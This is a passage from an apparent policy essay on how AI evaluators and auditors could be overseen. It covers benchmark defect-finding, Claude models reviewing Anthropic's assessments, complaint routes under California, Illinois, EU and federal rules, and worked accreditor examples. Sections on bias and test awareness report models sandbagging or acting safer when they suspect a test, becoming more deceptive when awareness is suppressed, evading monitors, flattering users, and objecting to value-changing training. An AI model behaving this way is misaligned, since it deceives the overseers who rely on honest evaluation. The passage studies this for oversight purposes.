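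In a field this small, publishing confirmed facts is better than publishing a league table. The collector could report, for example, that developers alleged 7 scoring errors in 500 tasks and a second party confirmed 4 of them. It should include the number of tasks because 4 errors in 500 is a much better record than 2 in 50. If the collector also publishes scores, it could use the median to limit the influence of one angry developer. Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3.5 and a median of 4. But the developer that gave the 1 might be the only one that looked closely, so the collector should investigate extreme ratings before publishing a median that obscures them.

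### A specimen form

The following form is an untested illustration. Staff who saw the relevant work would answer it under their own names and send it to a neutral collector. The answers from each stage would be final, and the collector would not combine them into a total score.

| Stage | Subject | Question | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Methods | What claim should the evaluation support? Which tasks, tools or budgets in the plan don't suit that claim, and what would you change? | The agreed plan |
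| Before testing | Methods | Who supplied each part of the harness, and who agreed to check it? | Setup records |
| Before testing | Likely effect of the verdict | Which results would delay the release, require extra safeguards or hurt sales? | Release criteria |
| After testing, before the verdict | Methods | For each of 30 tasks that the collector chose at random, did the evaluator score the answer correctly? | Tasks, answers and logs |
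| After testing, before the verdict | Consistency | What did the evaluator change after agreeing the plan, and when did it tell you? | Version history and messages |
| After testing, before the verdict | Consistency | If the evaluator repeated a test, what were both results, and how many tasks and attempts did each run have? | Results of each run |
| After testing, before the verdict | Cost | What did you spend on fees, computing credits and staff hours? Give each separately. | Invoices, usage logs and timesheets |
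| After testing, before the verdict | Cost | Which agreed dates did either side miss, why, and how many days did this add? | Contract and emails |
| After the verdict | Methods | Which sentences in the report are factually wrong? Would correcting each one make the model look safer or more dangerous? | The sentence and the record that contradicts it |

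## AI systems as judges of their own evaluators

A developer's staff can only report on a test from the outside, whereas the AI system actually took it. An evaluator or a neutral collector could therefore ask the system for feedback too. It could do several jobs, which need different kinds of trust:

- It could look for defects in test items, such as a wrong answer key. People can check each report, so they don't need to trust the system's motives. They only need its reports to be accurate often enough to be worth checking.
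- It could review an evaluator's written reasoning, for example by looking for evidence that a report left out. Only someone who knows that evidence can check the review, so most readers have to rely on the system's competence and impartiality.
- It could state a view on how the evaluator treated or described it. Logs can settle whether the evaluator broke a promise to it. But if the system calls a description of itself unfair, readers have to trust that this reflects more than its training and the wording of the question.

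No study seems to have measured how accurately AI models rate their evaluators. The available evidence concerns related abilities and biases, and it is much better on finding defects than on the other two jobs.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Researchers can find suspicious test questions without asking a model for its opinion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, gave several models exam questions and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. A comparison of the flagged questions with the original exam materials confirmed two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, and none among 48 questions from two other exams. One of the wrong keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

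The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question and could not be answered without it. A complaint about that last kind would be justified even though the answer key was right.

This method misses any wrong answer key that two or more models agree with. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) makes fuller use of models' answers. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the whole pattern of answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and the characteristics of each question. If the models that do best on other questions consistently choose B, while weaker ones choose the official answer, A, then A is probably wrong.

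Land and Bikel analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the items their method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The figure was 95% among the 200 most suspicious items, so a reviewer with little time could start there. They also looked for models that agreed with the wrong answer keys, which can be a sign that a model has memorised the benchmark. Such a model would be poor at finding the benchmark's errors, since it would mark the wrong answers as correct.

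Models can also inspect the questions directly. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to look for badly written multiple-choice questions, shortcuts to the answer, and questions that are already online. When GPT-5 searched Google, human judges agreed with 86% of its reports that a question was online, but it missed many other online questions, partly because the search tool returned only some of the results a person would see. GPT-5 was better at spotting writing flaws than an earlier specialised tool. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, which suggests that models miss defects in harder material too.

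### Planting defects to test the inspector

A third party can measure how well a model finds defects by planting known ones. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) did this with an Arabic version of an exam-style benchmark, putting errors such as wrong answer keys, unclear wording and questions with two correct answers into 10% of the questions in each topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. That model is now several generations old, so its result is out of date, but the test design still works.

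Suppose that an evaluator's test has 1,000 items and a third party wants to know how many of a model's complaints about it would be real. The third party takes 250 similar items that experts have checked carefully, plants defects in 50 and leaves 200 alone. The model reports 40 of the 50 planted defects, a hit rate of 80%. It also reports 10 of the 200 sound items, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of the items in the real test are bad, the model should report

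$$0.80 \times 100 = 80 \text{ real defects and } 0.05 \times 900 = 45 \text{ false ones}$$

so 80 of its 125 reports, or 64%, are real. The result depends heavily on how good the test was to begin with:

| Bad items in the test | Real defects reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% | 60 |

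A careful evaluator with 2% bad items would find that three quarters of the model's complaints were wrong and might conclude that the model was useless, while a careless evaluator, with more bad items, would find the same model very perceptive.

The third party usually won't know the share of bad items, but it can estimate it. If the model reports a share r of all items, with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the estimated share of bad items is

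$$\frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

With 125 reports in 1,000 items, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. People would still have to check the 125 reports to find out which are real, but that is much less work than checking all 1,000 items.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many defects are planted and how closely they resemble natural ones. With 50 planted defects, the 95% margin of error on the hit rate is about 11 percentage points either way. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. Anyone who solves a problem can notice a swapped answer key, but a hidden test that rejects some correct programs is harder to notice.

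A model could also be better at finding errors that lower its score than errors that raise it. The third party should therefore plant 25 defects that mark the model's correct answers as wrong and 25 that mark its wrong answers as correct. If the model found 24 of the first kind and 16 of the second, its overall hit rate would still be 80%, but correcting only the defects it reported would tend to leave its score too high.

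### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments

The closest current practice to a model reviewing an evaluator's reasoning is Anthropic's use of a Claude model to review its alignment assessments before publication, which it was doing by 2026. These assessments examine whether a model might deceive people or work against their wishes. Anthropic first included one in May 2025 in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

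Claude Mythos Preview reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the review stated that Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure, had left some questions about test awareness open, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed. It included another of these reviews in a June system card.

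Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes both the prompt and the review. Claude Mythos 5, not the model under test, wrote the review. It could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and could delegate work to other AI agents. Anthropic asked it to compare a near-final draft with those discussions, look for misrepresentations and missing concerns, and avoid reading earlier reviews of this kind so that they wouldn't influence it.

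The review called the draft "honest and often self-critical" but found two main shortfalls. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that it could pass on their claims without verifying them. The draft also understated internal measurements of how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study both problems further.

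These complaints are specific enough that a person with access to the same Slack channels could check them, but Anthropic doesn't report that any outsider did. The printed review ends by saying that Anthropic had made revisions in response to it. Mythos 5 couldn't have known that when it first reviewed the draft, so either it wrote what it expected Anthropic to do or the review was edited later. The card doesn't list the revisions next to the review, so readers can't tell how much the review changed the draft.

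Anthropic was also the evaluator here, so the exercise shows only how a company's model reviews that company's own work. A model might review a harsh report by METR or Apollo differently.

Anthropic already has material for a better test. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment. According to METR, the report's public version understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could give the public and private versions to a model that hasn't seen METR's conclusion and check whether it notices the understatement. Several such comparisons, including some where the two versions agree, would begin to show how reliable these reviews are.

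### Claude Opus 5 on its own description

Anthropic also asked Opus 5 to comment on a draft of its own system card. In three interviews, researchers gave it internal documents and technical papers and let it ask follow-up questions. Its main criticism of the draft was that Anthropic should take more seriously the possibility that training had shaped what the model says about itself. In one interview, it also objected that all its feedback channels ran through Anthropic.

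To its credit, Anthropic published both criticisms. The one about channels is easy to check, but the one about training is much harder to interpret. In separate automated interviews, 74.1% of Opus 5's responses included a warning that it might be answering positively only because Anthropic had trained it to. Anthropic considers the concern valid but suspects that the model repeats it because its training data discussed the problem. It therefore doesn't treat the warning as evidence that training had distorted the model's answers.

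Mowshowitz had raised a similar problem with an earlier model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he argued that Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. If he is right, a model's satisfaction or dissatisfaction with an assessment is weak evidence of whether the assessment was fair, since training can teach a model to be modest or critical as well as cheerful.

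The documents the researchers supplied may also have changed some answers. In the automated interviews, Opus 5 put the probability that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) at 41% on average. In the three interviews with extra documents, it gave 15% to 35%. Anthropic suggests the model may have anchored on an earlier model's answers, which were among the documents.

### Favouring its own side, or agreeing with the questioner

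Some models rate text more highly when they think they or a related model wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5, an older model, showed measurable favouritism. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the difference in ratings was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

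That is only partly reassuring, because a model might recognise its own style without a label, and favouring Claude's writing is different from favouring an evaluator who praised Claude.

Researchers could measure the second bias by giving a model the test suggested earlier for engineers, with two versions of a report that differ only in the verdict. Separate copies of the model could each rate one version without seeing the other, whereas an engineer who had read one version would recognise the other. With 400 reports, each rated once in each version, and a standard deviation of 1 point between ratings, the researchers could measure the average difference to within about 0.14 points.

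A model may also tell the questioner what they seem to want to hear. Opus 5 gave in to users who insisted on something it knew was wrong more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview did, though less often than Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a broader test of the newer Sonnet 5.5, in which another AI model checked about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and agreeing too readily. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight, but the judge, as an AI model itself, might have missed the kinds of flattery it would produce.

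Anthropic tried to measure the effect of leading questions in its automated interviews with Opus 5. Some interviewers steered the model towards positive answers about its circumstances and others towards negative ones. The model's ratings of its own sentiment differed by an average of 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, about the same as for Opus 4.8 and less than for the other models in the comparison. The ratings were fairly steady, but anyone collecting feedback on evaluators would still benefit from asking both "What did the evaluator get wrong?" and "What did the evaluator get right?" and publishing both sets of answers.

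### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how a model can exploit this by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance is hard to interpret for this reason. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples with a threat of retraining or a blocked release, and in 0% of the counterfactual samples without a threat. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it always would, or because it recognised the threat as a test.

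Anthropic has some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. Longform.social reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in earlier models.

The trend in models' awareness of being tested is hard to follow because evaluators mostly count how often a model mentions a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* noted in early 2026 that Apollo gave awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than several earlier models, but Anthropic's study of its internal workings found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude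 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar finding from OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A fall in these figures could mean that models are less aware of being tested, or just that their awareness is harder to see. Apollo made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol in a statement quoted by Forkast. OpenAI researchers found that some models' reasoning about tests and training became so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Some models have also become better at getting past monitors in tests, which makes their written reasoning weaker evidence.

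Evaluators can often reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested by making the test look more like ordinary work. A third party asking a model to report defects in test items could present them as a quiz that a teacher wants proofread. But nobody can ask a model for feedback on its evaluator without revealing that there was an evaluation.

### Taking the questions out of the developer's hands

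Even a model that answered sincerely would not be independent of its developer, because the developer's training shaped its views. Anthropic asked Opus 5 the same 41 questions at regular intervals during training. Before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), the model often objected to training that would modify its values but trusted the interview process. Afterward, it mostly accepted such training, with some objections, and its answers about the interviews were neutral or distrustful.

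So post-training made the model more agreeable to Anthropic in one respect and less agreeable in another. Anthropic says it didn't aim for the shifts it saw during post-training and doesn't know what caused them. A developer can evidently change a model's opinion of an assessment without trying to, and a developer that tried could presumably change it much more.

The developer can also choose the prompt and the quotation. If a model complains about its evaluator in 10% of interviews, the chance of at least one complaint in 25 interviews is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Anthropic ran about that many interviews for each question in its automated study. The developer could then print a genuine complaint if it disliked the evaluator, or a genuine compliment if it liked the evaluator.

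A third party could prevent this by writing the questions, deciding in advance how many times to ask them, and publishing all the answers or at least the share of each kind. Anthropic has let outsiders question a model before. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Eleos AI Research assessed the model and that a psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions with it. Anthropic later corrected the card's account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The error may have been due only to timing, but it is a good reason for outsiders to publish their results themselves.

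The third party should also put the same questions to models from other developers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI evaluators Anthropic used came largely from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. If models from three companies all reported the same missing evidence in an evaluator's report, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to one company's training. Their agreement still wouldn't prove that the evidence was missing, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

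Confidential evidence makes such comparisons harder, since Anthropic is unlikely to send its Slack messages to a model that runs on OpenAI's computers. A third party could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the developer's own machines. That model might be less capable than the developer's best one, so the third party should first test both on the same planted defects, including a few false statements inserted into a copy of the evaluator's report.

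## Who should receive the feedback, and what they can do with it

The specimen form goes to a neutral collector, but AI evaluation doesn't have one yet. A developer could send its feedback to the evaluator itself, to the public, to an industry body, or to an accreditor or regulator. (An accreditor checks whether evaluators are competent and vouches for those that are.) These recipients differ in what they can verify and in what would happen after a bad rating.

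### Four possible recipients

The evaluator can check a factual complaint fastest, because it has the tasks, the answer keys and the transcripts. If a developer reports a wrong answer key, the evaluator may be able to fix it the same day. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract may also change things that didn't need fixing, such as a strict scoring rule that the developer disliked.

The public can check only what the two sides publish, which may not include the evidence in dispute. Its reaction can still do an evaluator a lot of harm. If a large company announced that an evaluator's work was incompetent, donors and other clients might leave before anyone had checked the claim.

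The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, would probably sympathise with the company that complained. The AI Evaluator Forum's members are evaluators, who might protect a colleague or be glad to see a competitor in trouble. Either forum could ask its members to share records. The evaluators' forum could also expel a member, but an expelled evaluator could carry on working.

An accreditor or regulator with legal powers could demand an evaluator's files on several clients and find unequal treatment that no single developer can see. It could also stop an incompetent evaluator from working, so an accreditor's or regulator's mistakes would do more harm than those of any other recipient of the feedback.

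| Recipient | What it can verify | Whom it depends on | What a bad rating would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Its own scoring, harness and dates | Developers, for work and access | A correction, or a milder verdict next time |
| Public | Published material | Developers and evaluators, for disclosure | Loss of trust, donors or clients |
| Industry body | Whatever members agree to share | Its members | A warning or expulsion |
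| Accreditor or regulator | Files from several clients, if it has the power to demand them | Whoever funds it, and experts from a small field | An investigation, then possibly suspension |

A developer can send different kinds of feedback to different recipients. It could report factual errors to the evaluator and copy in the accreditor, which would step in if the two sides disagreed. The public would get the confirmed findings. Scores and opinions could go to the evaluator as advice and have no effect on its accreditation. Otherwise, an evaluator could lose its accreditation because a developer was annoyed at a harsh verdict.

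### Complaints about certification bodies

Certification bodies audit companies' management systems, such as their procedures for quality or information security. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so certification bodies have much the same conflict of interest as AI evaluators.

Bodies that certify management systems are governed by an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its 2015 edition requires them to have a public complaints procedure, in which someone with no earlier involvement in the matter makes or approves the decision. They must not discriminate against anyone for complaining. Before an audit, a client can ask about the auditors' backgrounds and object to any of them, but the certification body has to change the team only if the objection is valid. The body also may not sell consultancy on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits,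 it must wait at least two years before certifying the system.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to these rules for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. For example, the bodies must have knowledge of AI. The standard covers a company's management system, so it would not settle whether an evaluator had properly tested a particular model's hacking ability.

A client unhappy with the outcome of its complaint can go to the accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain. UKAS normally expects the client to have tried the certification body's own procedure first. Accreditors read files, visit offices and watch auditors at work, and they can suspend a body that breaks the rules. The standard requires a body's managers to review client feedback. A body cannot gain or lose accreditation because of a satisfaction score, although client satisfaction still affects its income.

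### Audit firms, regulators and schools

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion.

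In 2024, inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures don't describe the average audit. But most of the clients had presumably been content with their auditor, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed many of the problems.

The inspected firm also sees a draft of the PCAOB's report and has at least 30 days to respond, and the PCAOB publishes the response with the report. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm fails to correct the problems in that time. AI evaluators might welcome a similar arrangement, but 12 months would be too long to keep criticisms of a broken test confidential while several developers were still relying on it.

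Regulators can also ask for opinions without giving anyone a veto. Under the UK's Regulators' Code, which has applied to many public regulators since 2014, regulators should regularly invite feedback, for example through satisfaction surveys of the businesses they regulate, and publish the results with data on complaints and appeals. Officials should not consider appeals against their own decisions.

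Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools in England, surveys schools after inspecting them and has often reported that about nine in ten say the inspection will help them improve. Yet in January 2024 a House of Commons committee found that Ofsted had lost the trust of many teachers. One possible reason for the difference is that unhappy schools don't answer the survey, or don't answer frankly because they expect the inspectors to return.

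The response rate matters a great deal. Suppose 40% of inspected schools respond (an invented rate) and 90% of those are satisfied. The satisfied respondents then make up 36% of all inspected schools. The true figure could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the schools that didn't respond were satisfied, to 96%, if all of them were. An AI accreditor that published a satisfaction score without the response rate would therefore tell readers very little.

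In all of these systems, a complaint is a reason to investigate, and any penalty depends on the findings. None of them makes an auditor's licence depend on client satisfaction.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that the state considers expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the Government Operations Agency run the scheme instead of the new state commission proposed in an earlier version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

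These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must be operationally and managerially independent of that company, and it must not control their conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organisations. The grounds it has to consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that raises reasonable doubts about their competence or objectivity, but not a developer's dissatisfaction. The law doesn't specify how anyone could report such conduct to the agency, and it doesn't mention retaliation.

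AB 1405 is compulsory and includes a complaint route. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. By the same date, the agency must provide a way on its website for "natural persons" to report misconduct by a registered auditor. A company is not a natural person, so a developer could not complain in its own name, but one of its engineers could. The agency may investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the state's attorney general. The auditor must first get written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board instead.

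The law would have covered one of the ties that Joe Bak-Coleman found missing from the AEF-1 checklist. It prohibits individuals from negotiating for a job with the audited company while they work on its audit. It also prohibits auditors from assigning anyone to the audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also prohibited auditors from joining the company within 12 months after the audit, but the final law doesn't.

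But the law covers only audits of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research would probably not have counted, so the rule on job talks would not have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report their employer, but it doesn't stop a developer from dropping an auditor that reached an unwelcome conclusion.

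Running the register may also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft of the bill. If 50 auditors split the lower figure through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford. Fees could be lower, since the final law might cost less and many more firms might register.

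### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

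The developer still chooses the auditor, receives the report first, and has 30 days to publish a copy. It can redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

The audit provisions set up no register of auditors and no way to complain about an auditor. The public can report serious safety incidents to the state, but those reports are about AI models rather than auditors. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act also gives employees who raise safety concerns confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection. That could help a developer's employee who warned about a misleading audit, if the warning counted as a safety concern.

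The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to have outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. The evaluators should be independent of the developer, have the right expertise and protect confidential information. The code doesn't create a register of evaluators, but it does include the promise not to retaliate against them, which neither California law has.

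Under the EU's AI Act, which the code helps developers comply with, companies that build on someone else's model have the right to complain to the European Commission about that model's developer, but no equivalent right to complain about an evaluator. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer doesn't always choose the evaluator.

| Rule | When it applies | Who may complain about an evaluator | Who is protected from retaliation |
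|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | In effect from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No route in the law | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | Any natural person | The auditor's own employees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whistleblower duties from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | No route in the audit provisions | Employees who raise AI safety concerns |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, for developers that sign it | No route in the code | Independent external evaluators who meet its conditions |

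Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three. That may be true of what developers must disclose, but the states' rules on auditors still differ considerably.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so it may change or never pass.

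The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finished report before the government saw it.

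The department would have to revoke a licence if the evaluator lost its independence from the AI industry, failed to follow its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or used obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless the evaluator showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

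This would make leniency much riskier for evaluators. It might also encourage them to recommend every remedy they could think of, so that they could later point to the right one. It would write outcome bias into law unless the department judged evaluators by what a competent evaluator could have known at the time.

### Proposals for overseeing evaluators

Before these laws passed, Brundage and colleagues called for credible oversight of auditors in January 2026. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. AB 1405 imposes one only on people moving from a company to its auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, to make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

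They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which would help a recipient judge complaints by showing how much an auditor has verified for itself. At the lowest level, which they consider current best practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception. A developer that supplied wrong data for a low-level audit could hardly blame the auditor for relying on that data.

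Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that accreditors should oversee evaluators, and reports that AI assurance has no shared definitions of independence or conflict of interest. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN similarly said that evaluators paid by their clients will never look fully impartial unless someone above them enforces the rules.

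Fathom has an interest in the answer. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of the bill. Most of the people Fathom quotes run or work for firms that sell assurance, and they might gain if accreditation kept out cheaper competitors. Their diagnosis is plausible despite these interests.

Fathom also describes a practical difficulty for accreditors. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she always has to work out with the client what a good result would be, because clear standards don't exist. If a client helped choose the criteria and later complains about them, the accreditor has to look at what the two sides agreed. Fathom adds that nobody knows who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm, so an evaluator might hesitate to admit a mistake that someone could use against it in court.

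### A complaint from start to finish

In this invented example, an evaluator called Birch tests a model made by a developer called Alder. The test has 500 hacking tasks, and both sides have agreed that a score of 50% or more requires extra safeguards. The model passes 270 tasks, or 54%.

Alder complains to an accreditor that 50 of the tasks, a tenth of the total, are broken. It lists them and attaches transcripts that it says show Birch's grader accepting attacks that didn't work. If Alder is right about all 50, the model really passed only 220 tasks, or 44%, and doesn't need the safeguards. The accreditor accepts the complaint because someone can check it, and sends a copy to Birch. Birch publishes its report on schedule, with a note that a complaint is pending.

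The accreditor then randomly picks 25 of the tasks on Alder's list and 75 of the other 450, mixes them, and gives them to Cedar, a second evaluator, for re-performance, which means repeating part of an evaluation to see whether the result holds. The accreditor chooses Cedar by lot from several qualified evaluators and pays it a flat fee. Cedar doesn't know which tasks Alder listed, or that the accreditor has added 10 tasks whose condition is already known to check whether Cedar is doing the work properly.

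Cedar reruns the grader on the model's stored answers and tests by hand whether each attack works. It finds that 15 of the 25 listed tasks are broken in the way Alder described. Among the other 75, it finds 3 in which the grader rejected an attack that worked. The estimated number of broken tasks in the whole test is

$$\frac{15}{25} \times 50 + \frac{3}{75} \times 450 = 30 + 18 = 48$$

That is close to the tenth that Alder alleged, but 18 of the estimated 48 errors had lowered the model's score. Correcting only the errors on Alder's list would reduce the score to 240 out of 500 (48%), which is below the threshold. Correcting those 18 as well would give 258 (51.6%).

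But the estimate is too rough to settle the verdict. With 3 broken tasks in a sample of 75, the true rate among the unlisted tasks could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%, or roughly 4 to 50 tasks. The accreditor therefore asks Cedar to check the remaining 400. In total, Cedar finds 31 broken tasks among those listed and 19 among the others.

Birch replies that two of the 31 disputed passes were correct. In both, the attack gained access to a machine but stole nothing, and the plan that Alder had signed counted access as success. The accreditor reads the plan and agrees. Birch therefore wrongly counted 29 tasks as passes and 19 as failures, so the corrected score is 270 − 29 + 19 = 260, or 52%.

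The accreditor publishes the result with Birch's reply. It reports that 48 of the 500 tasks (9.6%) were broken, that the corrected score is 52%, and that Alder still needs the extra safeguards. Birch repairs the tasks and recalculates the scores of two other developers it had tested with the same set.

Alder's complaint was largely correct, and it improved the test without changing the verdict. The accreditor would have little reason to suspend Birch over a first finding like this. Birch's share of broken tasks was about a third of what OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro. The case for suspension would be much stronger if Birch refused to repair its tasks, or if later checks kept finding the same fault in its graders.

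At two hours a task, checking the sample would take 200 hours and checking all 500 tasks would take 1,000, or about six months' work for one person, so the accreditor should go beyond the sample only when the result could change a decision. The accreditor would also need Birch's stored answers and grading code. AB 1405 would help because it requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

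### A complaint made in bad faith

Now suppose that Alder knows the test is sound but lists 50 tasks anyway to discredit the verdict. The accreditor follows the same steps. Cedar finds 1 broken task among the 25 from Alder's list and 3 among the other 75, so the listed tasks are no worse than the rest. If even 10 of the 50 had been broken, Cedar would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of finding no more than one in the sample. The accreditor stops there and publishes the figures.

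Alder has gained little from its complaint. Birch had already published its report, so the complaint didn't delay it, and readers can see that Alder's list was mostly wrong. Alder wouldn't do better by listing all 500 tasks, because the sample would then show how few of them were broken.

The accreditor doesn't have to decide whether Alder lied or made an honest mistake, since one failed complaint can't show which. If a developer's complaints kept failing, the accreditor could ask it to pay a deposit, refundable if most of the sampled claims held up. A large deposit would hardly affect a leading AI company, but it might deter a small one with a good complaint.

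Some complaints don't fit this route. If Alder said Birch's staff were hostile, there would be nothing to sample. The accreditor could pass the remark on to Birch, but it shouldn't let the remark affect Birch's accreditation without evidence of misconduct, such as abusive messages.

Developers will seldom complain about errors in their favour. The accreditor should therefore also accept complaints from evaluators' staff and from people who rely on the reports. It should also repeat some evaluations that nobody has complained about, as the researchers did with their random back-checks in Gujarat.

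### If the industry captures the recipient

An accreditor can come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. The PCAOB's history shows this is a realistic worry. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised the papers for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

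Congress had tried to make the PCAOB independent. Listed companies and brokers provide most of its money through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't retaliate by cutting its budget. Only two of its five board members may be certified public accountants. These rules didn't stop KPMG from getting the information, but they forced it to do so secretly.

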